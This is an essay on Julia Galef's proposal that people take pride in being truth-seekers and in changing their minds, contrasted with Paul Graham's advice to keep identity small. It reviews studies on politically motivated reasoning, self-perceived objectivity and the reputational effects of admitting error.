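# Scout identity: Julia Galef's case for taking pride in changing your mind

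## How beliefs become part of a person's identity, and how to loosen them

People with a scout identity see themselves as truth seekers and take pride in what that requires, such as admitting error. The American writer Julia Galef proposed the idea in the last part of *The Scout Mindset* (2021), a book about why people defend mistaken beliefs and how they can do so less. Galef begins by observing that beliefs often become part of how people see themselves, which makes them very hard to give up. She gives advice on loosening that attachment before she proposes adopting a scout identity.

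Galef hosts the podcast *Rationally Speaking* and, according to Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, was a co-founder and president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The nonprofit, founded in 2012, ran workshops on reasoning about careers and personal decisions. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), Galef said she had naively assumed that teaching people about cognitive biases and logical fallacies would make them reason better. Several years of this work changed her mind. She had also seen people on internet forums accuse others of fallacies without checking their own arguments for them. She still thought people needed to know about biases, but the bottleneck was whether they wanted to use that knowledge to find out what was true. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, similarly says of those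 years that learning about the existence of biases did not seem to help much. Both accounts are insiders' impressions, not results from a controlled trial.

### Soldiers, scouts and updates

Soldier mindset is Galef's term for reasoning that aims to defend what one already believes or wants to believe. Psychologists call it directionally motivated reasoning. A person reasoning this way asks "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one, which holds the unwelcome claim to a higher standard of proof. Scout mindset is the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were, and a person with this motivation asks "Is it true?" about both kinds of claim.

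Galef argues that the same person can be a soldier on one topic and a scout on another, depending on how much they gain from the truth and how much from a particular answer. Someone looking up the address of an appointment wants the right one and has no reason to prefer any other. On a political question, a person gains almost nothing directly from being right, but agreeing with their own side feels good at once. Deciding whether to leave a partner is a mixed case because the right answer matters a great deal, but one possible answer is painful. Galef concludes that people slip into soldier mindset more often than is good for them, because defending a belief feels rewarding immediately, while the benefit of finding an error comes later, when they avoid repeating a mistake.

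Part of Galef's remedy is to speak of "updating" rather than "admitting a mistake", because people tend to hear "I was wrong" as "I screwed up". An update is a change in how confident one is in a claim, made in response to evidence or argument. Galef thinks people needn't apologise for a conclusion that was sensible given what they knew at the time, only for negligence, such as following a process they should have known was bad. *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter account of her book on the forum The Motte, quotes her describing an update as "routine" and "low-key". Her models are the forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied. They predicted world events unusually well, partly by revising their views a little at a time.

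An update can be small. Someone who goes from 90% to 70% sure that global warming is fake has updated without changing sides, and Alexander points out that this hurts less than declaring oneself dead wrong. Mike Smith, in Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023), reports that Galef concedes the word "update" lessens the sting without removing it.

### Embattled and proud

Some beliefs stay painful to revise, whatever we call the revision. In chapter 13, Galef distinguishes agreeing with a belief from identifying with it, and describes two feelings that turn agreement into identity. The first is feeling embattled. Mockery or stigma makes people want to defend a belief and binds them to others who hold it. The second is pride, which people feel when they see the belief as a sign of some virtue in themselves.

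Galef's example is the dispute between mothers who breastfeed and mothers who use formula. How the two compare for a baby's health is an empirical question, but the two camps have fought for years and call each other names. Mothers who use formula feel that they must constantly explain themselves and that others judge them to be bad mothers. Mothers who breastfeed feel embattled because many workplaces have no comfortable place to pump milk and nursing in public draws offended stares. Some of them argue that they are treated worse, since restaurants do not throw anyone out for using a bottle. Each camp's sense of being attacked also reinforces the other's. A script by Rational Animations, a video channel that adapted these chapters, quotes Galef's remark that declaring one's superiority "can feel like a legitimate response" to constant criticism. The other camp hears only the claim to superiority.

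HxLibraries' *Hold your identity up to the light*, an essay on the book, lists the eight signs that Galef gives for spotting such a belief:

- introducing it with "I believe"
- annoyance when someone criticises the ideology
- defiant language, as on "Proud Nerd" merchandise
- a righteous tone ("Period. Full stop.")
- gatekeeping, or telling others that they do not count as members unless they meet some condition
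- schadenfreude when a rival group suffers a humiliation
- epithets for the other side
- a feeling of having to defend the view.

The first sign, the phrase "I believe", is the most open to dispute. The reviewer on The Motte points out that it can also mark a statement as opinion, and that Galef elsewhere praises Benjamin Franklin for this kind of hedging. The journalist Tom Chivers, writing for UnHerd in 2021, gives the example "I believe that women are changing the world!", where the first two words declare an allegiance and express no doubt. Gatekeeping is ambiguous too, since a person may only want a word to keep its meaning. Chivers also found the signs much easier to see in others, and when he examined himself he could come up with only a few mild epithets. The list is therefore more useful for prompting people to re-examine their own views than for diagnosing anyone.

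### Few labels, or labels worn lightly

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham had already proposed a more drastic remedy in *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009). He begins with online forums, where any mention of religion turns into a religious argument, while a thread about the programming language JavaScript usually does not. People feel they need some expertise to comment on JavaScript, but only strong convictions to comment on religion or politics.

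Graham argues that arguments about religion and politics are fruitless because people make these subjects part of their identity, and that people who argue from identity are partisans by definition. He rejects another explanation, that religious and political questions have no definite answers and so nobody can be proved wrong. Some political questions do have definite answers, such as how much a new government policy will cost, and people argue about them just as fruitlessly.

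Whether a discussion degenerates therefore depends on who takes part, not on the topic. A discussion of a battle will probably degenerate if it includes citizens of the countries that fought it, but a discussion of a Bronze Age battle probably won't, because hardly anyone would know which side to be on. Ford and Chevrolet pickup trucks can start a quarrel among some people, and so can programming languages among programmers who identify with one of them. Graham warns against inferring from such quarrels that all languages must be equally good. Some are better than others, and people whose identities aren't involved can usefully discuss which.

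Graham then turns from conversation to private thought, arguing that if people cannot think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity, then, other things being equal, the best plan is to let as few things into it as possible. He writes that "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you," so he recommends going beyond tolerating people with other labels and not considering oneself an *x* at all.

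The last step in Graham's argument is weaker than the earlier ones. Arguments between partisans may go badly because each wants to win in front of an audience, which would not show that either thinks badly in private. Graham offers the theory as a conjecture ("if it's right") and supports it with familiar examples rather than data.

Galef tried something close to this advice. She resolved to avoid labels such as "vegan" but found this impractical, because labels save tedious explanations, as when a guest tells a host "I'm a vegetarian". In chapter 14 she therefore recommends keeping a label for as long as it fits one's views, but holding it lightly, as "a description, not a flag". Her example is a party supporter who is happy when her party wins because she expects it to govern better, and who feels no urge to taunt the losers. Such a person can also disagree with some members of her own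 group, and has no duty to defend everyone who shares the label. Graham treats the label itself as the danger, whereas Galef worries about the pride and sense of obligation that come with it, which can fade while the person keeps using the label.

To check whether people hold an identity lightly, Galef uses the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A person passes Caplan's version by explaining an opponent's ideology so convincingly that others cannot tell the explanation from a real believer's. This takes knowledge, but Galef also considers it an emotional test, because someone with a strongly held identity will be tempted to caricature the other side. Failing is probably more informative than passing, since a good speechwriter could imitate the other side perfectly and remain just as partisan.

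The phrase "hold your identity lightly" has met resistance. The HxLibraries essay opens with its writer walking away from the desk after reading it, because identity was a central source of pride and meaning in the writer's life. The essay argues that identity can bring peace of mind, purpose, belonging and a shared view of the world, and that Galef gives these benefits too little weight. It suggests that people try to understand their identities better, for instance by stating a conviction and asking "why?" five times in a row to reach its roots. The essay also draws on the political writer Christopher Beem, who sees the problem as tribalism, in which every part of a person's identity lines up with one political side. Beem recommends belonging to many small groups that cut across one another, which means having more identities, whereas Graham wants people to have fewer.

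Much of this is compatible with Galef's advice. A person can value a community and draw purpose from it while treating its factual claims as open to revision. Asking why one believes something is already a scout's exercise. A commenter on the Rational Animations script similarly suggested that identities can rest on values and goals, which may never change, while beliefs about how to achieve them do.

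The reply works less well where a factual claim is the core of the identity. In *Scout Mindset*, a review for fellow Christians, Chris Krycho argues that if Christianity is true, believers ought to invest their whole identity in it, and Galef's general advice must be wrong. Krycho still accepts most of her criticisms, including as criticisms of Christians, and proposes humility as the remedy, because a humble believer can be wholly committed and still be glad to learn of an error. This changes how a person holds the belief but leaves it at the centre of their life. Humility about lesser errors does not settle the harder question of whether someone so committed could give up the central claim if the evidence went against it.

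### Tests of the premise

This advice assumes that identity distorts reasoning. In chapter 4, Galef makes a stronger claim, that intelligence and knowledge don't protect people from this. She cites a survey of Americans by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. Among people with the lowest scores for what Galef calls scientific intelligence, about 33% of both liberals and conservatives believed in human-caused global warming. Among those with the highest scores, nearly 100% of liberals and 20% of conservatives did. Galef argues that if people used knowledge to find the truth, the views of better-informed people should converge.

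The survey compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show that learning more science caused people's views to diverge. Well-informed liberals and conservatives may also trust different sources. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2022) reports a similar pattern for concern about immigration, and says that something other than motivated reasoning may explain it.

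To test how politics affects reasoning, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave participants invented results from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with the ban and fell in 75, while in cities without it crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in about 75% of the cities with the ban and about 84% of those without, so the ban went with less crime. Many people compare 223 with 107 instead of comparing proportions, and conclude that the ban increased crime. Other participants saw the opposite result, or the same numbers in a study of a skin cream. Participants who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream, and on gun results that suited their politics. When the correct answer went against their politics, their skill gave them no advantage, so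 the participants who were best with numbers were the most polarised over the gun results.

Most later tests have not supported that last finding. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, report that a large preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), in which the researchers committed to their analysis in advance, produced inconsistent findings. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, also call that replication's results mixed; among the other attempts they list, one independent team reproduced the original finding and several did not. Their own test had 2,355 participants from a representative American panel, twice as many as the original, and one of the original researchers had agreed the panel was suitable. It covered gun control and four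 other divisive issues: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political identity. Numeracy raised accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, the bias even appeared mainly among the less numerate, though the difference between them and the more numerate was not statistically significant.

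These results undermine the idea that clever partisans use their skill to mislead themselves, at least when they read a table of numbers. The 9.3-point gap still supports the premise that identity biases reasoning. A weaker form of Galef's warning still holds too, because numerate people made fewer errors overall, but their errors leaned towards their own side as much as other people's did. The new tests also don't overturn the divergence in Kahan's climate survey, which concerns what people believe rather than how they read unfamiliar data.

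It is less certain how much of the bias comes from identity and how much from people's prior opinions on the issue. In Yu and Opfer's own test of 1,000 American adults, numeracy did not increase bias when they grouped participants by political identity. It did when they grouped them by prior opinion on the specific question, even when the question was about skin cream, where hardly anyone has an identity to protect. If most of the bias comes from prior opinions, identifying less strongly with a party would remove only part of it. Stagnaro and colleagues, who had the more representative sample, found that both mattered. After they took prior beliefs into account, a match with political identity still added about 8 points of accuracy, and a match with prior beliefs added about 6.

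The bias also doesn't appear on every partisan subject. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. All these experiments compare people who already differ in their politics. None tests whether persuading participants to hold a political identity more lightly helps them read the table better, which is the effect Galef's advice depends on.

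## Choosing what to take pride in

Holding an identity lightly gives people less reason to defend a belief, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for their own mistakes. In chapter 15 of *The Scout Mindset*, Galef proposes identity itself as a source of that motivation.

People find hard things easier when they fit their idea of who they are. Rational Animations' *When beliefs become identities, truth-seeking becomes hard* gives the example of someone who identifies as a maths person and finds studying maths rewarding today, even though its practical benefits may be years away. Galef applies the same reasoning to admitting an error, which is also unpleasant now but helps later. People who take pride in admitting errors get some of the reward immediately, because they feel satisfied that they acted like the person they want to be.

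Adopting a scout identity requires less of people than simply putting truth before comfort. According to *Book Review*, Galef thinks people adopt soldier mindset for six kinds of benefit: comfort, self-esteem, morale, persuading others, looking good and belonging. A scout identity lets people get at least two of these, self-esteem and looking good, by behaving differently.

In *The book that changed how I think about thinking*, a 2021 Vox interview by Dylan Matthews, Galef warned against taking pride in "always having the right answer", because that discourages people from noticing when they are wrong. She recommended taking pride instead in the ability to admit when one is wrong and to distinguish between levels of certainty in one's beliefs.

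Someone who was proud only of admitting error could satisfy that pride by confessing to trivial mistakes or giving up sound beliefs at the first objection. Taking pride in the second ability, distinguishing levels of certainty, makes it equally important not to concede too much. People can also measure this ability by checking their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a set of claims, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

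Chapter 6 describes a way to find out how sure someone is of a prediction. The person chooses between winning a prize if self-driving cars come to market within a year and winning it by drawing the one grey ball from a sack of four. If they prefer to draw a ball, they put the chance of the cars below 25%. If they then prefer to bet on the cars when the sack holds eight balls, still with only one grey, their estimate is between 12.5% and 25%.

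Rational Animations questions the whole idea, since identities usually form slowly and people don't choose them. But Galef only asks people to notice small occasions, such as conceding a point in an argument, and count them as successes. If this works, the identity would grow gradually out of the habit. The maths example makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show how much satisfaction people get from conceding a point, or whether that is enough when they could lose a job or a friendship.

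### The sign in the empty cupboard

Graham advises people to take on as few labels as possible, but he makes a similar exception in a footnote. He writes that it may be a net gain to include a few things in one's identity, such as being a scientist. He compares "scientist" to a placeholder, like writing "NMI" for "no middle initial" on a form, because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular belief. A biblical literalist has to reject natural selection, but a scientist doesn't have to accept it, only to follow the evidence. He also compares the label to a sign in a cupboard saying that the cupboard must be kept empty, which is inside the cupboard but not in the ordinary sense.

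Graham and Galef disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both would allow an identity based on how a person reaches conclusions. Graham hardly counts it as an identity at all. He values it because it keeps other identities out, which it could do even if nobody cared about it. Galef wants people to feel it strongly enough to change what they do, because otherwise it would give them no reward for admitting a mistake.

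The label "scout" also comes with some beliefs, so it isn't quite the empty cupboard Graham describes. Galef argues that people undervalue the truth and can nearly always find comfort and motivation without deceiving themselves. That is an empirical claim, and someone who is proud of being a scout has a motive to defend it. If a good study found that overconfident people build more successful companies, a proud scout might examine its methods more harshly than those of a study that found the opposite. Galef's treatment of the question is fairly balanced. She accepts that self-deception can make people happy, but rejects the research presented as evidence that it generally does. On start-ups she relies on examples, such as Jeff Bezos, who according to Astral Codex Ten gave Amazon a 30% chance of success at the outset.

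A person who takes on the scout label may also believe something more personal, that they see things as they are. They can believe this without any evidence, and it may make all their other beliefs look better founded.

### The professor and the Golgi apparatus

Galef's model of a scout comes from a story that the biologist Richard Dawkins tells about his student years in the zoology department at Oxford. Biologists were then arguing over whether the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, was real or an illusion created by the methods used to observe it. An elderly professor, one of the department's most respected zoologists, was well known for holding that it was an illusion.

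A young visiting scholar from the United States gave a talk presenting compelling new evidence that the structure was real. Throughout the talk, people in the audience kept glancing at the professor to see his reaction. At the end he walked to the front of the hall, shook the visitor's hand and thanked him. "I have been wrong these fifteen years," he said, and the audience burst into applause. Dawkins writes that the memory still brings a lump to his throat. Galef says the story affects her the same way, and that wanting to be that kind of person is often enough to make her choose scout mindset when she is tempted not to.

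The story shows why someone might admire the professor and how a role model could motivate a reader, but not what motivated the professor himself. He may have prided himself on honesty, or the evidence may have been so good that holding out would have been embarrassing. He had also been wrong for fifteen years before a visitor brought the decisive evidence, so the story shows him accepting a refutation gracefully, which is easier than searching for one.

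Bethany Brookshire, a scientist, complained online that men who emailed her wrote "Ms. Brookshire" while women wrote "Dr. Brookshire", and the post went viral. As it spread, she wanted to be sure it was true, so she went through hundreds of old emails and found that men had been more likely than women to call her "Dr." She published the result in a second post, which readers generally received well. Her case is better evidence than the professor's of someone wanting to know the truth, because nobody forced her to check and she risked having to retract a popular claim.

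Two other people changed their minds about views central to their careers. Jerry Taylor, who argued against climate science on television for a living, began to doubt his position during a debate, looked into it further and became a climate activist. Joshua Harris, a pastor, was 21 when he wrote *I Kissed Dating Goodbye*, a book against dating before marriage. He retracted it about twenty years later, after many readers told him it had hurt them.

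In Astral Codex Ten's summary of Galef's view, these people could change their minds because being a scout mattered more to them than being, say, a climate sceptic. Galef chose the cases because they ended in an admission of error, so they can't show how often pride in truth-seeking leads to one. People who were just as proud of their honesty but never found their mistakes would not be among them. *Book Review* makes this complaint about the book's anecdotes in general, using the example of Steven Callahan, a sailor who survived 76 days adrift in the Atlantic. Galef credits his clear thinking with saving him, but other sailors may have thought just as clearly and drowned.

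The happy endings also make admitting an error look safe. The professor got applause and Brookshire a friendly reception, but Galef's other hero, the French officer Georges Picquart, got neither. In the 1890s Picquart took over the army's counter-espionage department after it had helped convict Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany. Picquart was an antisemite and disliked Dreyfus, but when he went through the evidence he found the case flimsy and said so. His colleagues brushed him off, the army put him in jail, and it took years to clear Dreyfus. Whatever satisfaction Picquart took in being honest had to outweigh all of this. Most people risk much less by admitting an error, so a small inner reward is more likely to be enough.

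### Smugness and the feeling of objectivity

Matthews objected that a scout identity might cause the problems it is supposed to cure, because Galef told readers that belonging to a team distorts their thinking and then invited them to join another one. People who called themselves scouts might criticise each other less and become smug about criticism from outside. A commenter on the Rational Animations script mocked the same attitude: "Look at us, the truth seekers."

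Galef replied that the trick is to choose strategically what to be proud of, so that people reward themselves and each other for things that help them see clearly. A scout who takes pride in admitting mistakes loses that source of pride by refusing to admit one. Matthews was not convinced that this would be enough, given his own loyalty to fellow effective altruists.

The reply deals well with the smugness of people who refuse to concede a point, but less well with the smugness of people who concede points readily and feel superior to everyone who doesn't. Feeling superior gives them a reason to discount outsiders' arguments before hearing them. Pride is also one of the two feelings that, according to Galef, turn a belief into an identity. Her proposal is safe only while people take pride in particular acts rather than in the kind of person they are.

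Galef sees this danger, and in chapter 4, long before she proposes the scout identity, she warns that feeling objective does not make anyone a scout. The more objective people think they are, the more they trust their intuitions and the less inclined they are to question them. Her example is the physicist Lawrence Krauss, a friend of the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Asked about the accusations against Epstein, Krauss said that as a scientist he judged things on empirical evidence, had seen nothing wrong himself, and would believe Epstein over other people. Galef answers that Krauss trusted his friend more than he trusted the women and the investigators. The case also counts against Graham's footnote, because although the label "scientist" may not commit anyone to a particular belief, Krauss used it to lend authority to a belief that had little to do with science.

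The psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) tested a similar idea in experiments on hiring. They led some participants to think of themselves as objective, then asked them to evaluate job applicants. These participants relied more on their own sexist beliefs and on gender stereotypes that the researchers had subtly brought to mind. They suggest that people who feel objective assume that whatever thoughts occur to them are objective too, and so feel free to act on them.

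Later attempts have not reproduced these results. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a rerun of one of the experiments with male university students in Japan found no significant effects. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann himself, ran a much more ambitious test in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), and describe the original samples as small. Their participants judged male and female candidates for chief of police, a stereotypically male job. Men slightly favoured the female candidates, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and did so more strongly when the researchers had made the men feel objective. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had predicted that men would discriminate against women.

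Tierney and colleagues found that participants who strongly rejected sexism, or who had taken part in similar studies before, tended to prefer the women. So feeling objective may still strengthen whatever leaning a person already has, and the common leaning may have changed since 2007. But a result would support this version only if researchers had predicted its direction in advance.

Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, did find the original pattern, with age in place of gender. They asked 1,590 people to rate an applicant for a marketing job at a trendy company, describing him as either 31 or 54 years old. Some participants first answered five questions about their own objectivity, such as whether their decision making was "rational and objective". Others first answered five mild questions about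 their own bias, such as whether they occasionally just went with what they wanted. A control group answered one of the two sets after rating the applicant. The ratings ran from 1 to 6:

| Questions before the rating | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 |
|---|---|---|
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| About being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 |

The control group treated the two applicants about equally, while both other groups preferred the younger man. So thinking about their own possible bias helped participants no more than thinking about their objectivity. Lindner and colleagues suggest that both sets of questions reinforced a sense of being objective, because 96% of those asked agreed at least slightly that they were objective and only 47% agreed that they could be biased. This explanation is uncertain, because participants who answered the objectivity questions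 first did not rate themselves as more objective than those who answered them afterwards. Answering any questions about their own judgement may have been enough to change how participants rated the applicants.

The hiring experiments only weakly support the claim that feeling objective makes people more biased. They also tested a feeling that lasted a few minutes, whereas Galef proposes a lasting pride in admitting error. There is better support for the more modest claim that people's belief in their own objectivity is little evidence that they are objective. The psychologist Pronin (2006) writes that people rarely recognise their own susceptibility to self-flattering bias, and still claim to be objective after learning about such biases.

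### Judging by conduct

Galef's safeguard is to ignore the feeling and look at behaviour. "The only real sign of a scout is whether you act like one," she writes, and she gives five signs to look for:

- telling other people when one realises that they were right
- taking personal criticism well, by acting on it and not retaliating
- trying to prove oneself wrong
- taking precautions against fooling oneself
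- seeking out good critics of one's ideas.

The professor showed the first of these and Brookshire showed the third. Galef's most telling check is whether people can name times when they were soldiers. Someone who can't is more likely to have missed those times than to have had none. In Lindner and colleagues' study, more than half of participants would not agree even slightly with very mild statements about their own bias. Naming an actual occasion is harder to do, and to fake, than agreeing with a general statement, because it requires a date, a subject and a mistake.

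People still score themselves on these signs, and they may remember thanking one critic but forget that they ignored five others. The signs are most useful when other people can check them, as with a published correction.

The signs also differ in how much they can achieve. Wanting to be fair is often not enough. Lindner and colleagues reminded half of their participants that the law forbids discrimination by age, among other things. The reminder raised the ratings of both applicants but did not change the gap between them. Participants also said that the applicant's age had only slightly affected their decision. The researchers point out that to correct a bias, people have to know that it could affect them, want to correct it, know how large it is and have enough control over their thinking to adjust for it. Pride in truth-seeking mainly helps people want to correct their biases.

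A precaution can work on its own. Tierney and colleagues describe an experiment by Ebersole (2019) about whether day care is as good for children as care at home. Participants read about studies that used different methods and reached opposite conclusions. They tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted what they already believed. Other participants, who had to say which method was more valid before they saw any results, did not show this bias.

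The same experiment included parents, and people planning to have children, who believed home care was better but used day care or expected to, so they had good reason to hope day care was just as good. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people favoured the evidence they hoped for, but Ebersole's participants favoured the evidence that fitted their beliefs, even though it was bad news for them. If people are biased towards what they already think, and not only towards what they want, then sincerely wanting the truth will leave much of the bias in place. The fourth sign matters most here. Deciding in advance what would count as good evidence helped people whatever they thought of themselves, and a scout identity would be useful if it made them do this more often.

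## Choosing people who respect a change of mind

It is easier to keep taking pride in admitting errors among people who admire it, so the rest of chapter 15 is about choosing who to spend time with. In *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, the economist Arnold Kling highlights Galef's claim that social circles shape people's identities "almost without our noticing". She concludes that one of the most effective ways for people to change how they think, at least over the medium to long term, is to change who they spend time with.

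Two benefits of soldier mindset, looking good and belonging, depend on what the people around you admire. Someone who concedes a point to an opponent loses standing in a group that prizes loyalty, but may gain it in one that prizes honesty. In a passage from the book that readers copied into Goodreads' *The Scout Mindset Quotes*, Galef warns that all social groups expect members to share some beliefs, such as that children are a blessing or that the group's cause is worthy. Groups rarely expel dissenters, but dissent can still estrange them from the other members.

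Galef supports the advice mainly with examples. In *Chapter 15*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, she explained that she had spent months reading research on motivated reasoning and thought most of it "pretty bad". She kept only a handful of studies because she did not want to imply rigour that the field lacked. That is a fair reason for citing little, but the size of the effect remains unknown. People also choose friends who already think as they do, so similarity between friends doesn't show how much they have changed each other.

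### Whom to join, attract, follow and imitate

Galef's example of a good community is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. *Book Review* quotes her saying that disagreeing with the consensus there "won't cost me any social points", as long as she is making a good-faith effort to work things out.

People can also attract the company they want by how they behave. Galef argues that nobody can please everyone, so people might as well try to please those they respect. Her example is a blogger named Luke, who in 2010 was at the centre of an online argument over whether one of his posts was sexist. He said that he had considered his critics' arguments and still saw nothing wrong with the post, but was open to changing his mind. He then published a list, "Why It's Plausible I'm Wrong", which summarised and linked to some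 of the best arguments against him and explained why they had not persuaded him.

A few days later, when the debate had passed 1,500 comments across several blogs, Luke announced that an argument had finally persuaded him that the post was morally wrong. He expected to lose readers who had defended him, on top of those he had already lost over the original post. Galef wrote to tell him that she admired him for resisting pressure but changing his mind in response to an argument.

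The list matters more to the story than the reversal. Someone who gives in after 1,500 comments may just be tired of the abuse. But Luke had already stated which arguments he understood and where he thought they failed, so readers had some reason to believe that a better argument had changed his mind. His critics could also see from the list what they still had to show. Anyone can publish a list like this before knowing whether they will change their mind, and it will probably put off partisans on both sides. Galef recommends filtering an audience this way, although it suits people who can manage with a smaller one.

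Galef advises people to give their attention online to honest writers and ignore the trolls and overconfident pundits. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that this takes "monastic dedication", because much of the worst material is addictive and the platforms amplify it. One commenter replied that monks exist and that anyone could become one. Another had left social media altogether and found that it worked well. But leaving also means losing the good writers, so it isn't the remedy Galef proposes. The objection stands for people who want to stay on a platform and read it selectively.

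Following people from the other side at random can make matters worse. In chapter 12, Galef describes an experiment by a Michigan magazine in which two liberal professors and a conservative retired engineer swapped news sources for a week. Each ended the week finding the other side more biased and grating than before. In a larger study, Twitter users spent a month following an automated account that reposted views from the opposing side. Conservatives became markedly more conservative, while liberals moved slightly to the left, though their shift was not statistically significant. Galef therefore recommends that readers choose opponents they like or respect, who share some of their premises or goals and who acknowledge uncertainty. The danger is that people will pick the opponents who disagree with them least.

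Role models are the easiest people to choose because there is no need to meet them. One of Galef's is the zoology professor who thanked a visitor for proving him wrong.

### Which communities Galef names

Reviewers disagree about which communities Galef uses as examples. Scott Alexander lists rationalists, effective altruists and the Reddit forum r/changemyview. The essayist Freddie deBoer writes that she picks ChangeAView, later called CeaseFire, rather than the rationalist movement, which developed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

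The sentence about "social points" shows that the chapter discusses effective altruism. The disagreement over the forum is mostly about names, because the founder of r/changemyview also set up ChangeAView, a separate site with the same purpose. It is less clear whether Galef recommends the rationalist movement. deBoer found index entries for "rationality", but none that referred to the movement and none for Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known founder. The book describes Alexander only as a psychiatrist and blogger. deBoer suspects that Galef was keeping her distance from a movement he finds insular and arrogant, though he admits that he may be reading too much into an absence. She was also writing for a general audience, who didn't need the movement's history. deBoer's evidence is more specific than Alexander's passing remark, so it seems more likely that Galef praises the rationalists' habits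 and some individual rationalists than that she recommends the movement by name.

The forum r/changemyview builds respect for a change of mind into its rules. A person posts an opinion with the reasons for it, and must be open to changing it. Direct replies must challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster answers with a delta, the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change, and explains what changed. The total number of deltas each user has earned appears beside their name.

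The points therefore go to the person who did the persuading. This gives opponents a reason to find out what the poster actually thinks, since insults seldom earn a delta. The person who changes their mind gets the less formal reward of having done what the forum exists for, in front of people who came hoping to see it. A small change is enough for a delta, so most deltas mark updates rather than complete reversals. But a delta records only that someone was persuaded, and a skilled arguer can earn one for a false claim. People may also post opinions they hold loosely and keep the ones that matter most to them off the forum.

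### The audience in the reader's head

Alexander thinks these chapters work by peer pressure. Galef has argued that emotions stop people from reasoning well, and a book can't do much about its readers' emotions directly. So she introduces readers to many admirable people who changed their minds, then to whole communities of such people, and makes clear how much she respects them all.

He compares this to a theory of psychotherapy in which people carry an inner voice, trained by the people they know, that tells them what others would think. Someone surrounded by troubled people gets bad advice from that voice. In therapy, the voice of a therapist they admire, whose credentials carry the authority of respectable society, gradually replaces it. Galef's readers are similarly supposed to acquire a new imagined audience that applauds when they admit a mistake.

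If Alexander is right, the method helps because readers can imagine an audience whenever they are tempted to cling to a view, even if their colleagues would mock them for backing down. It would also appeal to the social motives behind soldier mindset, which a list of biases would not.

The weakness is that approval can support any belief. Galef offers a "conformity test", in which people ask whether they would still hold a view if others no longer did. Readers who value scout mindset because impressive people do would fail that test. An imagined audience can also applaud the wrong thing, since a dramatic confession is easier to see than a month of careful checking that leaves a view unchanged. Peer pressure seems a reasonable way to start a habit, because almost all habits begin with imitation. It becomes a problem if readers never find reasons of their own, such as decisions that went better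 because they caught an error in time.

### What happens to people's reputations

Real audiences may be less generous than imagined ones. Galef argues that social costs such as looking foolish "feel a lot more significant than they actually are", because other people think about us less than we suppose. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) tested something close to this in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*. They asked 281 published scientists to imagine that other researchers had repeated a study and failed to get the original result. Some imagined that the study was their own, and others that it was someone else's.

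The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would harm a researcher's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg also varied whether the original researcher admitted having been wrong, and found that admitting it did less harm than refusing to. But they only compared responses to a failure that was already public, so the study doesn't show whether volunteering an error that nobody else has found helps a scientist's reputation. The scientists were also judging an imaginary colleague, with no job or grant at stake.

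*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies, with 5,552 participants, of how people judge leaders who change their minds. Participants considered leaders who had first defended their position on moral grounds more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had defended it on practical grounds. They judged the moral leaders most harshly when they disagreed with the new view, but the penalty remained even among participants who fully endorsed it. The researchers suggest this is because people hear a moral stance as a promise.

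They also tried various ways of softening the penalty, but only one showed promise. Some justifications for the change made leaders look more courageous, though no less hypocritical.

So how people react to a change of mind depends on the subject and on who is watching. Scientists are supposed to follow the evidence, so a scientist who concedes is doing the job, while a politician's supporters may have chosen him or her for standing firm. This fits Galef's advice to seek out an audience that respects updates, but it also limits her reassurance about the social consequences, because few people can choose every audience they answer to. They therefore have a reason to be careful about how they first state a view. Someone who defends a policy because it seems to work can abandon it more easily than someone who has called its opponents wicked.

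### Loyalty to a good group

People who prize honesty can still treat their community as a team to defend. In the Vox interview, Matthews said he objected to the substance of critical coverage of Scott Alexander, whom he regarded as a fellow effective altruist. But he also felt an instinct to protect "one of us", which he said scared him.

Galef answered with an exercise. Before deciding whether a criticism is true, she imagines that it is and asks how bad that would be. She pictures the tweet she would write to acknowledge that the critic had a point, and remembers that she has done this before without disaster. This takes a few seconds, and once the outcome seems bearable, she can consider whether the criticism is right. She had used the same method after treating a friend inconsiderately. For a week she told herself that she didn't need to apologise. Then she drafted an apology in her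 head, realised that the friend would probably appreciate it, and saw that she owed it.

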